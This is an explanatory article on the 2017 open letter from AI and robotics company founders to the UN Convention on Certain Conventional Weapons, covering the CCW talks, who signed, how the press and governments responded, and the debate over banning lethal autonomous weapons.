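# The 2017 open letter from AI and robotics founders to the UN weapons convention

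## What were states discussing in Geneva, and what had the 2015 letter asked for?

On 21 August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies published an open letter to the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons. The signatories included Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, and Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of the AI company DeepMind. They warned that weapons able to pick and attack their own targets could become a third revolution in warfare, and they asked the states to find a way to protect people from them. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, helped to organise the letter, according to *Killer robots* (2017), the accompanying press release from the Future of Life Institute (FLI). FLI, a non-profit founded in 2014, had also hosted a much larger letter that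 AI researchers published in 2015. By then diplomats in Geneva had already held two meetings about autonomous weapons.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

A lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS) is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The researchers' letter, which FLI hosts as *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for and attacks, by itself, anyone who fits its user's description of the people to kill. The letter excludes remotely piloted drones and cruise missiles as long as humans make all the targeting decisions. A drone's pilot may be on another continent, and a cruise missile can fly itself for hundreds of kilometres, but a person still chooses the target.

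States have never fully agreed on which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants a treaty, reported in *States convene to discuss killer robots* (2017) that the United States and others held that such weapons "do not exist" and that the term excludes precision-guided munitions, defensive systems and piloted drones. But in *Diplomatic Efforts to Address Killer Robots Falter* (2017), the campaign wrote that the US, China, Israel, South Korea, Russia and the UK already used several autonomous systems "with various degrees of human control". Both accounts can be true if "lethal autonomous weapon" means only a machine with no human oversight at all. The definition determines whether a ban would cover any weapons that armies already own.

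### A treaty built to take additions

States adopted the CCW in October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983. *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, describes its two layers. The framework convention contains general provisions, such as how a state joins and how members negotiate new agreements. The prohibitions are in five protocols, which are separate agreements attached to the framework. They cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded ordnance left behind after a war.

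Any state that has joined the convention, known as a High Contracting Party, may propose another protocol. A protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it and binds only the states that accept it, so membership varies. In July 2023 the convention had 126 parties, the protocol on blinding lasers had 109, and the one on unexploded ordnance had 97. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons often cite the 1995 laser protocol because states agreed to it before anyone had used such a laser in war.

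The consensus rule makes a sixth protocol hard to get. A CCW decision passes only if no member objects, so a single state can block new treaty text or even a sentence in a report. A state that dislikes a proposal can still let it pass, so it has to decide whether it objects strongly enough to stop everyone else from adopting it.

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) took up autonomous weapons in 2017. Despite its name, the group is open to every member state, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists non-member states, international organisations and non-governmental groups among those who may attend. It cannot make law. Under the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) of that year's meeting of the parties, the group adopts its report by consensus and submits it to the parties' next annual meeting, which decides what to do about it. A proposal for a ban would thus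 need consensus in the group, and then among the parties, before negotiations on a text could begin. Earlier expert groups have still led to new protocols, as the campaign noted in *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016).

### The talks from 2013 to 2016

The subject reached the UN through its human rights system. Christof Heyns, the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, wrote a report on "lethal autonomous robotics" in April 2013 and raised the matter at the Human Rights Council in May. UNSW's *Killer robots* (2017), a notice from Walsh's university, names Heyns as the first to call on the UN to address these weapons.

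Six months later the CCW took it up. Gandenberger (2013) reported on the negotiation in *CCW adopts mandate to discuss killer robots* for Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament meetings. On 11 November the French ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, proposed an informal meeting of experts to discuss "questions related to emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Most of the states that spoke supported him, including the US, China, the UK and Israel. States then argued over the wording. India obtained a clause tying the talks to the purposes of the convention. Cuba wanted to remove "emerging technologies", but Israel and the US refused. China tried unsuccessfully to add "existing" technologies. On 15 November the parties adopted the mandate by consensus. It kept the word "emerging", which suited states that preferred to discuss future weapons rather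 than current ones.

Simon-Michel chaired the first meeting, from 13 to 16 May 2014. Delegates discussed "meaningful human control", the idea that a person must keep real judgment over the use of force. Many thought the idea useful, while others wanted to study it further, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda*. The chair's report listed a ban as one of four ways forward. A number of states endorsed a ban, but most wanted more discussion before choosing any of the four. Michael Biontino of Germany chaired a second meeting in April 2015 and a third in April 2016.

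At the first two meetings, the experts only discussed the subject, and the chair reported on his own responsibility. For the third, the parties changed the terms slightly so that the experts could "agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, 2016). The experts agreed to recommend a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

The Fifth Review Conference, the CCW's main meeting, normally held every five years, created the group on 16 December 2016. The group was to meet for ten days in 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India, as set out in Decision 1 of the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). Its task was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options", according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*. It had no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and the states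 that supported the group did not all want one. France, the UK and the US spoke of sharing best practices and of more openness about states' legal reviews of new weapons. China for the first time saw a need for a new international instrument. Russia openly opposed the group but did not block it.

According to the press release for the 2017 letter, 123 member nations agreed to this unanimously, and 19 "of these" called for an outright ban. In fact, only 89 of the convention's 123 parties at the time attended the conference, and some of the 19 were not parties. Going by the campaign's year-end list of ban supporters in *2017* (2017), minus the three that joined that November, the 19 included Ghana and Zimbabwe, which attended the Review Conference as observers, and Egypt, which had signed the convention but not ratified it. Twelve of the 19 were Latin American. None was a permanent member of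 the Security Council, and none was among the six states that the campaign named as users of partly autonomous systems. Under a consensus rule, the absence of those six states probably mattered more than the total number of supporters.

### The session that did not take place

Decision 1 scheduled the GGE's first session for 24 to 28 April 2017 if funding arrived by 1 March, and otherwise for 21 to 25 August, with a second session in November. The April date lapsed, and on 30 May Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador who was to preside over the parties' 2017 meeting, announced that the August session was cancelled too, for lack of funds. Schmitt (2017) pointed out in *Money Woes Curtail 'Killer Robot' Talks* that this cut the year's talks by half.

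UN rules had always required cash in advance, but states routinely paid late, and the UN did not enforce the rules strictly until about 2016. It then brought in new accounting standards and a new administrative system called Umoja. After that, according to Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017), the secretariat could not convene a meeting until it had the money in hand and members had settled their arrears. Unpaid dues had almost stopped the December 2016 conference, where the parties acknowledged that funds had to be available 90 days before any meeting. For a session opening on 21 August, that meant 23 May, a week before Rowland's announcement.

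Most of the blame fell on Brazil. The campaign, citing the UN's official summary, wrote that Brazil accounted for 86 percent of the outstanding contributions to four disarmament treaties taken together, though people often repeat the figure as if it described the CCW alone. In a letter to Brazil's foreign minister on 26 April, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) wrote that Brazil owed $238,906 of the CCW's $564,698 in arrears on 31 March, or 42 percent. Brazil had last paid its CCW dues in 2010, so the criticism was fair. But other states owed the remaining $325,792, so payment by Brazil that spring would not by itself have cleared the arrears. Brazil did pay around September, when it owed 70 percent of the CCW's arrears, presumably because others had paid first. The deficit then fell to $56,000.

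The campaign hinted more than once that money was not the real reason for the setback. It offered no evidence of another reason, and Rowland cancelled some other CCW activities at the same time, which suggests an ordinary cash shortage.

### The researchers' letter of 2015

Walsh and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, presented the first letter in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015, at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). In four paragraphs, the signatories defined autonomous weapons and wrote that such systems would be feasible, practically if not legally, "within years, not decades".

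The signatories mentioned that replacing soldiers with machines spares the owner's troops and, for the same reason, makes going to war easier. People argue about this trade-off more than anything else about these weapons, but the signatories did not try to weigh it. They thought the main question was whether a global arms race in AI weapons would start. If any major military power pushed ahead, they argued, others would follow almost inevitably, and the race would end with autonomous weapons as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".

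The argument depends mostly on the comparison with a rifle. Nuclear weapons need materials that are expensive and hard to obtain, which has helped to keep the number of nuclear states small. Autonomous weapons need no such materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and some would eventually reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market. The signatories thought the weapons ideal for assassination, for subduing a population and for selectively killing members of one ethnic group. So even a military power that expects to win the race has a reason not to start it, because it could not keep the weapons to itself. The argument is weakest at its first step, the claim that a race would be "virtually inevitable" once a major power pushed ahead. The signatories gave no historical case to support it.

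Their other argument was partly, and openly, about their profession's own interests. Most chemists and biologists have no interest in making chemical or biological weapons, and they have broadly supported the treaties against them. Physicists similarly supported the bans on space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. The signatories wrote that AI researchers likewise did not want to build AI weapons, and did not want others to "tarnish their field" by doing so and provoke a public backlash that would deprive society of the benefits of AI.

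The letter closes with a request for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". This is narrower than the definition at the top of the letter. A defensive system that shoots down incoming missiles without waiting for an operator would meet the definition, but the ban might well not cover it. The signatories did not explain where offence begins or how much control is meaningful, and the Geneva delegates had already found the second question difficult. The letter does not mention the UN or the CCW. Walsh made the link to Geneva when he said that the aim was to "help move the UN talks along", as Communications of the ACM (2015) reported.

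Signature counts for the 2015 letter vary widely, partly because some include only researchers. According to the 2017 press release, more than 1,000 AI researchers had signed the letter when it was released. *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) gave over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people on 29 July 2015. A later copy of the letter from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) gives 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others, so specialists made up about 15 percent of the 20,171 signatories. By May 2026 the total on FLI's page had reached 34,378. The signatories included Stephen Hawking, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Musk, who signed the founders' letter two years later.

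In the 2017 press release, Walsh said that the 2015 letter "helped push this issue up the agenda at the United Nations" and helped to begin formal talks. States had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in November 2013, twenty months before the letter, and had held two of their three informal meetings by the time it came out. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs traces the start of the process to Heyns's report, and its timeline has no entry for the letter. The decision to create the GGE, which made the talks formal, did come after the letter, as did the change that allowed the experts to recommend it. The parties made that change in November 2015, at their first annual meeting after the letter, but otherwise left the mandate much as it was, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots* (2015). The timing is consistent with Walsh's claim, but equally consistent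 with a process that had been moving slowly from one meeting to the next since 2013.

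## What does the 2017 letter say, and who wrote and signed it?

Two years after the researchers' letter, Walsh organised a second one, this time from founders of AI and robotics companies. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he said he wanted to show that industry shared the researchers' concerns and to help move the UN talks forward. He also thought the public needed to know that the talks had stalled "for the want of a few hundred thousand dollars".

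### The text

The letter, which FLI still hosts as *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), has fewer than 300 words. The signatories first describe themselves as "companies building the technologies" that others may repurpose for autonomous weapons, and say they therefore feel "especially responsible" for raising the alarm. They do not say that they make weapons, but software that lets a warehouse robot recognise objects and steer around them could also help a weapon find a target, so a company can contribute to such weapons without selling to an army.

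They then welcome the decision to create the GGE and write that many of their researchers and engineers are "eager to offer technical advice". Such advice could have helped diplomats. Every delegation had arms control expertise, but only a few had specialists in AI or robotics, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Manifestos and open letters* (2018). The signatories do not say who would give the advice, or how.

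The founders praise the choice of Gill as chair and ask the states to work to prevent an arms race in these weapons, protect civilians from their misuse, and avoid their destabilising effects. The arms race had been the main argument of the 2015 letter. The founders do not explain what they mean by destabilising effects, but Walsh later gave one example. His *Written Evidence (AIW0026)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in April 2023, compares opposing autonomous weapons to computer systems on the stock market that drive each other into a crash. An exchange can reverse the trades afterwards, which is impossible with the start of a war.

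The signatories regret that the GGE's first meeting, "due to start today", was cancelled because a few states had not paid their dues. The cancellation cut the year's talks from ten days to five. The signatories urge the parties to "double their efforts" in November.

Near the end of the letter, the founders warn that lethal autonomous weapons "threaten to become the third revolution in warfare". Bhandari (2017), writing for the news site SciDev.Net, explained that the first two were gunpowder and nuclear arms. The founders expect war on a larger scale than ever and at speeds that people cannot follow. They fear that despots and terrorists will use the weapons on innocent people, and that hackers will make the weapons behave in unwanted ways. The points about speed and hacking were not in the researchers' 2015 letter. The founders leave out most of the reasoning in that earlier letter, including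 the comparison with the Kalashnikov, and give no evidence for their predictions. They write, "We do not have long to act," but give no date. In their last sentence, they implore the states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

### The ban that is not in the letter

The 2017 letter does not contain the terms "ban", "treaty", "prohibition" or "human control". Its signatories do not define any weapon or propose any measure. The ban that researchers requested in 2015 was somewhat vague in scope, but a state could at least accept or refuse the request.

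Reporters got a different impression from the press release, which UNSW's engineering faculty wrote and FLI republished. UNSW wrote in the first sentence that the founders were urging the UN to address these weapons and "ban their use internationally". Conn's article for FLI, *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban* (2017), makes the same claim in its headline and opening paragraphs. The Guardian and The Washington Post ran similar headlines, which Simonite (2017), in *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical*, called misleading. Morris (2017) noted in Fortune that the letter was "more circumspect" than the press release, but his article was still headlined *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*.

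Some groups that wanted a ban described the letter more accurately than the newspapers did. Human Rights Watch's *Private Sector Demands Action on Killer Robots* (2017) described it as a call for "diplomatic action", and Article 36's *We do not have long to act* described it as a call for the CCW to redouble its effort. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told diplomats at a German event that August that the letter "should be viewed as supporting" the 2015 request, because the founders raised many concerns and demanded preventive action (*Statement by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, 2017). She probably would not have needed to add this if the founders had asked for a ban themselves.

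Someone at Walsh's university seems to have noticed the mismatch too. UNSW's *Open Letter to UN*, a later, undated page, changes the press release's headline so that the companies urge the UN to "act on" lethal autonomous weapons rather than ban them. It also omits the phrase about banning their use.

Rebecca Crootof, a legal scholar then at Yale, thought the letter's vagueness was "clearly intentional". An analyst who quoted her in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, guessed that the signatories agreed on the danger but not on the remedy. Walsh has not confirmed this. When IEEE Spectrum asked him how states should carry out the plea in the letter's last sentence, he said he believed an international ban was probably the best way, but he was giving his own opinion, not explaining why the letter doesn't ask for one. Two pieces of evidence fit the analyst's guess. Gariepy, the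 first signatory, told the same magazine that he knew of no feature an outsider could easily audit that separates fully autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones. And in November 2017 Walsh organised a letter from 122 Australian researchers to their prime minister that explicitly asked for a ban (UNSW, 2017), which shows he was willing to make the request in writing when the signatories were academics.

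If the guess is right, the looser wording gained signatures from founders who feared the weapons but doubted that a ban would work. It may also have suited the GGE, which could not negotiate a treaty anyway. But it meant that nobody could check whether states had done what the founders asked. A government opposed to any new law could say that it, too, was looking for a way to protect everyone. The wording also meant that the press release had to add a demand that most of the 116 founders had not made in this letter. All of this is inference, since neither Walsh nor the press release explains the choice.

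### Walsh as organiser

Walsh organised the letter. Conn wrote that he "organized and announced" it, Bhandari called it his "brainchild", and Walsh told the British inquiry that he had organised it but had only "helped release" the 2015 one. UNSW's press release called him "one of the organisers", which implies that others helped, but named none of them. The NZ Herald reported that Musk and Walsh had co-ordinated the release. Nothing from FLI, UNSW or Walsh supports that, and the reporter may have exaggerated Musk's role because he was the most famous signatory. FLI hosted and publicised the letter. None of these accounts identifies who drafted it. Walsh is not among the signatories, presumably because he was recruiting founders and was not one.

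He released the letter in Melbourne on Monday 21 August, at the opening of that year's IJCAI conference. UNSW had called a news conference for 11 a.m., but Morris's article had appeared about seven hours earlier, when it was still the afternoon of 20 August in New York. FLI's pages also give the 20 August date. The week's programme also included a public panel with Walsh and Russell called "Killer robots: The end of war?".

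### 116, 126, 137 or 110

The press release gives 116 founders from 26 countries, Conn gives "nearly 100 companies", and FLI's page now shows 110 signatures. Founders of the same company usually share one line, so the list has fewer lines than people. The list also grew after the launch, and FLI's page still lists Walsh as the contact for companies that want to join.

Three versions of the list of signatories survive. The oldest appears to be in a copy of *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* in the Dutch parliament's records. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has a longer version, and FLI has the longest. The table leaves out repeated names.

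| Version | Lines | People | Countries | DeepMind founders | Geoffrey Hinton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch parliament's copy | 89 | 114 | 26 | Suleyman | no |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | 100 | 125 | 28 | Suleyman, Hassabis | no |
| Future of Life Institute | 110 | 137 | 28 | Suleyman, Hassabis | yes |

The Dutch copy lists the same 26 countries as the press release, and its number of signatories is within two of the press release's 116. The second version has one person fewer than the "126 founders and directors" that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2017) reported. FLI's figure of 110 is the number of lines in its list. Those lines name 137 people, which matches the figure UNSW was using by November 2017. Nobody seems to have checked the lists very closely, since Shahid Memon of Vanora Robots appears twice in each of the three, and Suleyman appears twice in the campaign's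 version, once alone and once beside Hassabis.

It is unclear when Hassabis signed. Conn's article of 20 August names him, but the press release of the same date mentions Suleyman and not Hassabis. Either he signed at the last moment or FLI updated the article later.

### Who signed and who did not

FLI's page lists 137 people, 38 of them under the United States and 18 under the UK. Australia and India have nine each, France has eight, Switzerland seven, Russia three and China two. The campaign had named six states as users of partly autonomous weapons. Founders from four of them (the United States, the UK, Russia and China) signed the letter, but none from Israel or South Korea did.

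Most of the companies were small and sold to civilians. Aldebaran Robotics made the humanoid robots Nao and Pepper, Open Bionics makes prosthetic arms, and Cafe X built robotic coffee bars. UNSW wrote that the signatories' companies employed tens of thousands of researchers, roboticists and engineers and were worth billions of dollars, but Musk's Tesla and SpaceX presumably accounted for most of that. A few signatories had closer ties to the military. Junyang Woon of Infinium Robotics had been a naval warfare officer in Singapore, and Alain Garnier had founded ARISEM, which the French defence company Thales later bought.

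Walsh told Bhandari that the letter showed concern from industry and "not just researchers and academia". That is true of most signatories, but several of the best known in AI, such as Bengio, Hinton and Russell, were professors who had also founded a company, and Russell had helped to present the 2015 letter. Their signatures were weaker evidence that opinion in industry had changed than those of the robot makers.

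No founder of Google, Amazon, Facebook, Microsoft or Apple signed. Google came closest, because it owned DeepMind. The large arms companies are also missing. No version of the list includes Raytheon, Dassault, MiG or BAE Systems, which Morris named among the firms offering or developing autonomous weapons or the technology leading to them. The letter was for founders, and the founders of these old companies are dead, so the companies could hardly have been included. Still, their absence meant that the warning came mostly from people whose technology might end up in such weapons, not from the companies most likely to build them.

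### Three signatories' reasons

Gariepy, Bengio and Russell each went further than the letter when they gave their reasons in the press release. Gariepy, a co-founder of the Canadian company Clearpath Robotics, said that autonomous weapons were "on the cusp of development right now" and could harm innocent people and destabilise the world. He said they "should be banned on an international scale".

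Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had co-founded Element AI in Montreal, said he signed because using AI in autonomous weapons offended his sense of ethics, would probably lead to a dangerous escalation, and would hold back AI's good applications. He also thought the international community should deal with the matter, as it had with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. His worry about AI's good applications repeats the researchers' fear of a public backlash, which the founders had left out of their letter.

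Russell warned of new weapons of mass destruction, "in the form of vast swarms of lethal microdrones". He urged people to support the UN's efforts to create a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, though CCW member states were not negotiating one at the time.

### A founder's signature and a company's policy

Gariepy had already called for a ban three years earlier, in a statement he drafted for Clearpath. The campaign reprinted it in *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014), and he reused some of its phrases in 2017. Clearpath then had 56 employees, and its clients included the US and Canadian defence departments. In its introduction, the campaign quotes the company as having vouched not to make weaponised robots "that remove humans from the loop". In the statement, Clearpath called for an international ban and conceded that a computer might make fewer rash decisions under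 fire than a stressed soldier. But it argued that a robot could not refuse an inhumane order, and that computers would not be able to judge in the foreseeable future whether a target was legitimate or an attack proportionate. Clearpath kept its military clients and continued to supply them with autonomous systems for uses such as logistics and reconnaissance.

The campaign believed no company had made such a declaration before. The declaration became a company policy of refusing any work on lethal autonomous systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *Getting to Know Ryan Gariepy*. Clearpath's chief executive, Matt Rendall, publicly backed Gariepy when the company announced that he had signed the founders' letter (Clearpath Robotics, 2017).

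The founders' letter contains no promise of this kind. Its listed signatories are individuals, although they wrote "as companies" and UNSW presented the letter as the first joint stance by AI and robotics companies. Some had already sold the firms they signed for. Gary Marcus signed as the founder of Geometric Intelligence, which Uber already owned, and his signature did not bind Uber. Signing also did not oblige founders who still ran their companies to turn down military contracts. In 2018, DeepMind signed a separate pledge organised by FLI, this time as an organisation, and Clearpath signed it too, according to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018).

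## How was the letter received, and do the objections to it hold?

Most newspapers presented the letter as Elon Musk's demand for a ban. The Washington Times (2017) began its report with him and wrote that the founders were "urging the United Nations to ban autonomous weapons". It then quoted the second half of the letter, which contains no call for a ban. Reports also gave Musk a larger role as the story spread. Futurism's *Heeding the Warning* described the group as "led by serial entrepreneur Elon Musk", although he was one of 116 signatories.

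Like Morris at Fortune, Paul Scharre noticed that the founders had not asked for a ban. Scharre, a defence analyst, had led the Pentagon working group behind the American policy on autonomous weapons. In The Cipher Brief he complained of "obligatory Terminator and Robocop images" and warned readers not to infer from the publicity that a ban was getting closer. Human Rights Watch saw the letter as an opportunity, and two days after its launch urged states to open treaty negotiations in 2018, and to use another forum if the CCW continued to do nothing.

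### How governments replied

The Dutch parliament's foreign affairs committee asked the cabinet for a formal response to the letter. The foreign minister, Bert Koenders, sent it on 25 October 2017 in the *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken*. The cabinet shared the founders' disappointment about the cancelled session and understood their fear that AI could lead to fully autonomous weapons outside meaningful human control. Citing a 2015 report from two of its advisory bodies, the cabinet wrote that such weapons did not yet exist, but it already rejected developing or using them.

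The cabinet then remarked that the founders had made a general appeal without discussing specific measures, such as a moratorium. It thought they were right not to, because definitions and positions were still far apart, and the debate was further complicated by companies developing AI mainly for civilian purposes. In its view, scientists and companies therefore also had to look critically at AI and make sure it stayed under human control.

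The cabinet had three aims for the GGE's November meeting: a working definition of autonomous weapons, more discussion of meaningful human control, and a unanimous conclusion that every weapon must comply with international law. It also wanted more states to carry out weapons reviews, in which a government checks whether a new weapon would break international law before adopting it. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to carry out these reviews.

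The Dutch cabinet's reply was friendly, but the letter seems to have changed nothing in Dutch policy. The cabinet had rejected fully autonomous weapons since March 2016 and had worked to create the GGE that year. It treated the founders' request as only a call for continued debate, although they had asked states to prevent an arms race and protect civilians. In July 2018 the Netherlands had still not joined the countries that wanted a ban, according to the Dutch engineering magazine De Ingenieur.

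Some reporters mistook a British announcement for a reply to the letter. On 10 September 2017, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence in the media* (2017) previewed a new doctrine for unmanned aircraft and quoted the armed forces minister, Mark Lancaster, who promised that British weapons "will always be under human control". Futurism reported that Britain had banned fully autonomous weapons "in response to" the founders. But the ministry did not mention them, and the British disarmament group Article 36 noted in *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control* that the "slightly updated" doctrine reconfirmed an existing commitment.

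The commitment also covered very little. The ministry counted a weapon as autonomous only if it could "understand higher-level intent", which no machine could do at the time. The Royal Navy's Phalanx gun can detect, track and engage incoming missiles without immediate human supervision, but the ministry classed it as "automated", according to Watts's *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to a House of Lords inquiry. The ministry later withdrew the doctrine. In 2024, the UK Government told the UN that no state should develop fully autonomous weapons, which it described more broadly as those that operate without "context appropriate human involvement" or outside human responsibility.

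### Can anyone verify a ban on software?

IEEE Spectrum published the letter together with its own doubts about a ban. Its reasons were that autonomous systems have many civilian uses, commercial and military technology differ little, and a weapon with a human in the loop may differ very little from one without. Scharre gave a good example in the World Economic Forum's *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017). Several military powers were developing stealth drones that would have to fly deep into enemy territory with little or no radio contact. A state could restrict such a drone to fixed targets that people had approved in advance, or let it search for new ones. An inspector looking at the aircraft would probably see no difference, and the state could change the software afterward.

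Gariepy, who knew of no feature an inspector could check, proposed fail-safes that outsiders could audit. These would not prevent a weapon from firing by itself, but they would make it possible to trace who had authorised it to. He admitted that nobody had settled whether such an authorisation covers the release of a single weapon or the pursuit of a target for a set time. He also thought that if states came to see these weapons as an unacceptable way to fight, that pressure might restrain governments even without a ban.

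Walsh answered that states had already banned chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. This is a fair reply to the point about civilian technology, because chemistry and biology are mostly civilian too. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years, so a ban that nobody can verify is possible but risky. Scharre's historical list is similarly mixed. He counted the bans Walsh named as largely successful, along with those on cluster munitions and on nuclear weapons in space. He also listed cases in which armies held back without a treaty, such as neutron bombs. But twelfth-century attempts to ban the crossbow failed, as did early twentieth-century attempts to regulate submarines and aircraft.

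Scharre thought cheating was the bigger problem. He expected terrorists and rogue regimes to ignore a ban on autonomous weapons, just as Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad used chemical weapons despite the widespread horror at them. Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist in Sydney who had signed the 2015 letter, feared that a ban could prevent countries such as Australia from building defensive robots while others ignored it. She also pointed out that people can already drop a bomb from a shop-bought drone.

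All this counts against the founders' hope of protection from "despots and terrorists" more than against their hope of preventing an arms race. In an arms race, large armies order weapons in quantity and train with them, which is hard to hide completely. A treaty could plausibly slow an arms race even if it did little to stop a terrorist with a few modified drones.

### Where autonomy begins

Scharre also argued that the line between autonomous weapons and other weapons, which looks bright from a distance, "can be fuzzy up close", because weapons have gradually become more automatic over seventy years. Since the Second World War, militaries have fired homing torpedoes and missiles that steer themselves towards a target a person has chosen. By 2017, more than thirty countries had defences for ships, vehicles and bases that could automatically find and attack incoming threats under human supervision.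 Some of these threats, such as anti-tank rockets, arrive too fast for a soldier to stop.

Rebecca Crootof had reached a similar conclusion two years before the letter, in *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015). She complained that nobody had coherently defined autonomy in weapons for the purposes of the law of armed conflict, so people confused legal, ethical and political arguments. She proposed defining an autonomous weapon as one that can independently select and engage targets using the information it gathers. As her title indicates, some existing weapons meet this definition.

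The physicist Mark Gubrud replied directly in IEEE Spectrum's *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*. When he worked on arms control for nanotechnology, he looked for what was new in kind, not just smaller or faster, and settled on the decision to kill. In his view, letting a machine make that decision crosses a "bright red line" that most people already accept. But a supervised missile defence may also cross this line if it shoots at something with people aboard, so a ban would still need written exceptions.

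Scharre's own solution was to define the human's role instead of the machine's. Because people stay the same as technology changes, a rule about which decisions a person must make would last longer than a rule about what a weapon can do. This answers the objection fairly well. Lawmakers often have to draw a line on a continuous scale, and they can do so once they agree on what they want to protect, though the founders did not help them with that.

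The argument about definitions can also distract from the weapons themselves. Christian Enemark, a professor who gave evidence to the Lords inquiry, observed in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that disagreement about "autonomy" in general often displaces the question of why states should permit or prohibit a particular weapon. Some people then defend a weapon simply because it is not "fully autonomous". Recent wars have made this problem more serious. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the organisation's research on the Israeli military's automated digital tools in Gaza, some of which use AI, and on the risks these tools pose to civilians. It treats them separately from autonomous weapons. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves would not cover software that only advises the people who decide.

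### Could autonomous weapons spare civilians?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had made the humanitarian case for these weapons in Communications of the ACM two years before the founders' letter. Armies have killed civilians for millennia, and Arkin (2015) was pessimistic about reforming them. He argued that a robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure who is in front of it. It also feels no anger or fear, and would not be prone to what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress see what they expect to see. Arkin thought this had contributed to the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988.

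His proposal was narrower than people often assume. He wanted robots to work beside soldiers on limited missions, such as clearing a room or guarding the Korean demilitarised zone, in wars between states and not against insurgents who live among civilians. He also wanted a human override. Until researchers knew whether the benefits were real, he supported a moratorium on development and deployment, which is more than the founders asked for. He opposed only a permanent ban imposed before the research was done, and he would accept a ban if the research failed.

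The philosopher Jai Galliott recommended in 2015 that people welcome offensive autonomous weapons, and Walsh replied in The Conversation with *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*. By 2017, Walsh's short-term concern was that armies would hand decisions about life and death to machines that could not follow humanitarian law. "I worry more about stupid AI than smart AI", he told IEEE Spectrum. In the longer term, he thought capable machines would industrialise war.

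Scharre distinguished tasks that have a correct answer from those that require judgment. A machine might learn to tell whether a man is holding a rifle or a rake, but deciding how many civilian deaths are proportionate to a military gain takes judgment. He also asked whether people ought to keep some of these decisions even if machines became good at them.

The part of Walsh's reply that depended on machines being stupid is weaker than it was in 2017, because AI has improved. In 2014, a commission chaired by David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, thought lethal autonomous weapons for ground operations could not be programmed to obey the Geneva Conventions. Omand later wrote in Engelsberg Ideas' *Drone warfare with a moral code* that generative and agentic AI had changed his mind.

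But a machine that can tell civilians from soldiers helps civilians only if its owner wants it to. In New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry described a test about two years earlier with drones set to destroy anything in a given area. If that account is right, the drones did not need to recognise civilians or hesitate when in doubt, as Arkin's robots would. Any protection for civilians came from the people who chose the area.

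The founders also worried about users who would never install such restraint. According to Scientific American's *Don’t Let Robots Pull the Trigger*, Russell has argued that a single person could release enough tiny anti-personnel robots to kill many thousands. Arkin may well be right about what a careful army could do, but that does not address Russell's argument or the 2015 signatories' point, which Williams repeated, that robots make it easier to go to war.

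### Is existing law enough?

The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that a ban would not work but the existing laws of war could. Those laws already forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that cause disproportionate harm to them, whatever the weapon. The British government took a similar view. In a reply to campaigners that the charity UNA-UK published, it argued that new technology could help armies obey humanitarian law, and that a treaty that hampered the technology's legitimate use "would be counterproductive".

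The United States also relied on its own policy, a Pentagon directive that requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The technology journalist Nichols called that phrase "strikingly non-committal". According to Scientific American, the United States argued that the policy already kept soldiers in control and that premature regulation could hold back valuable AI research.

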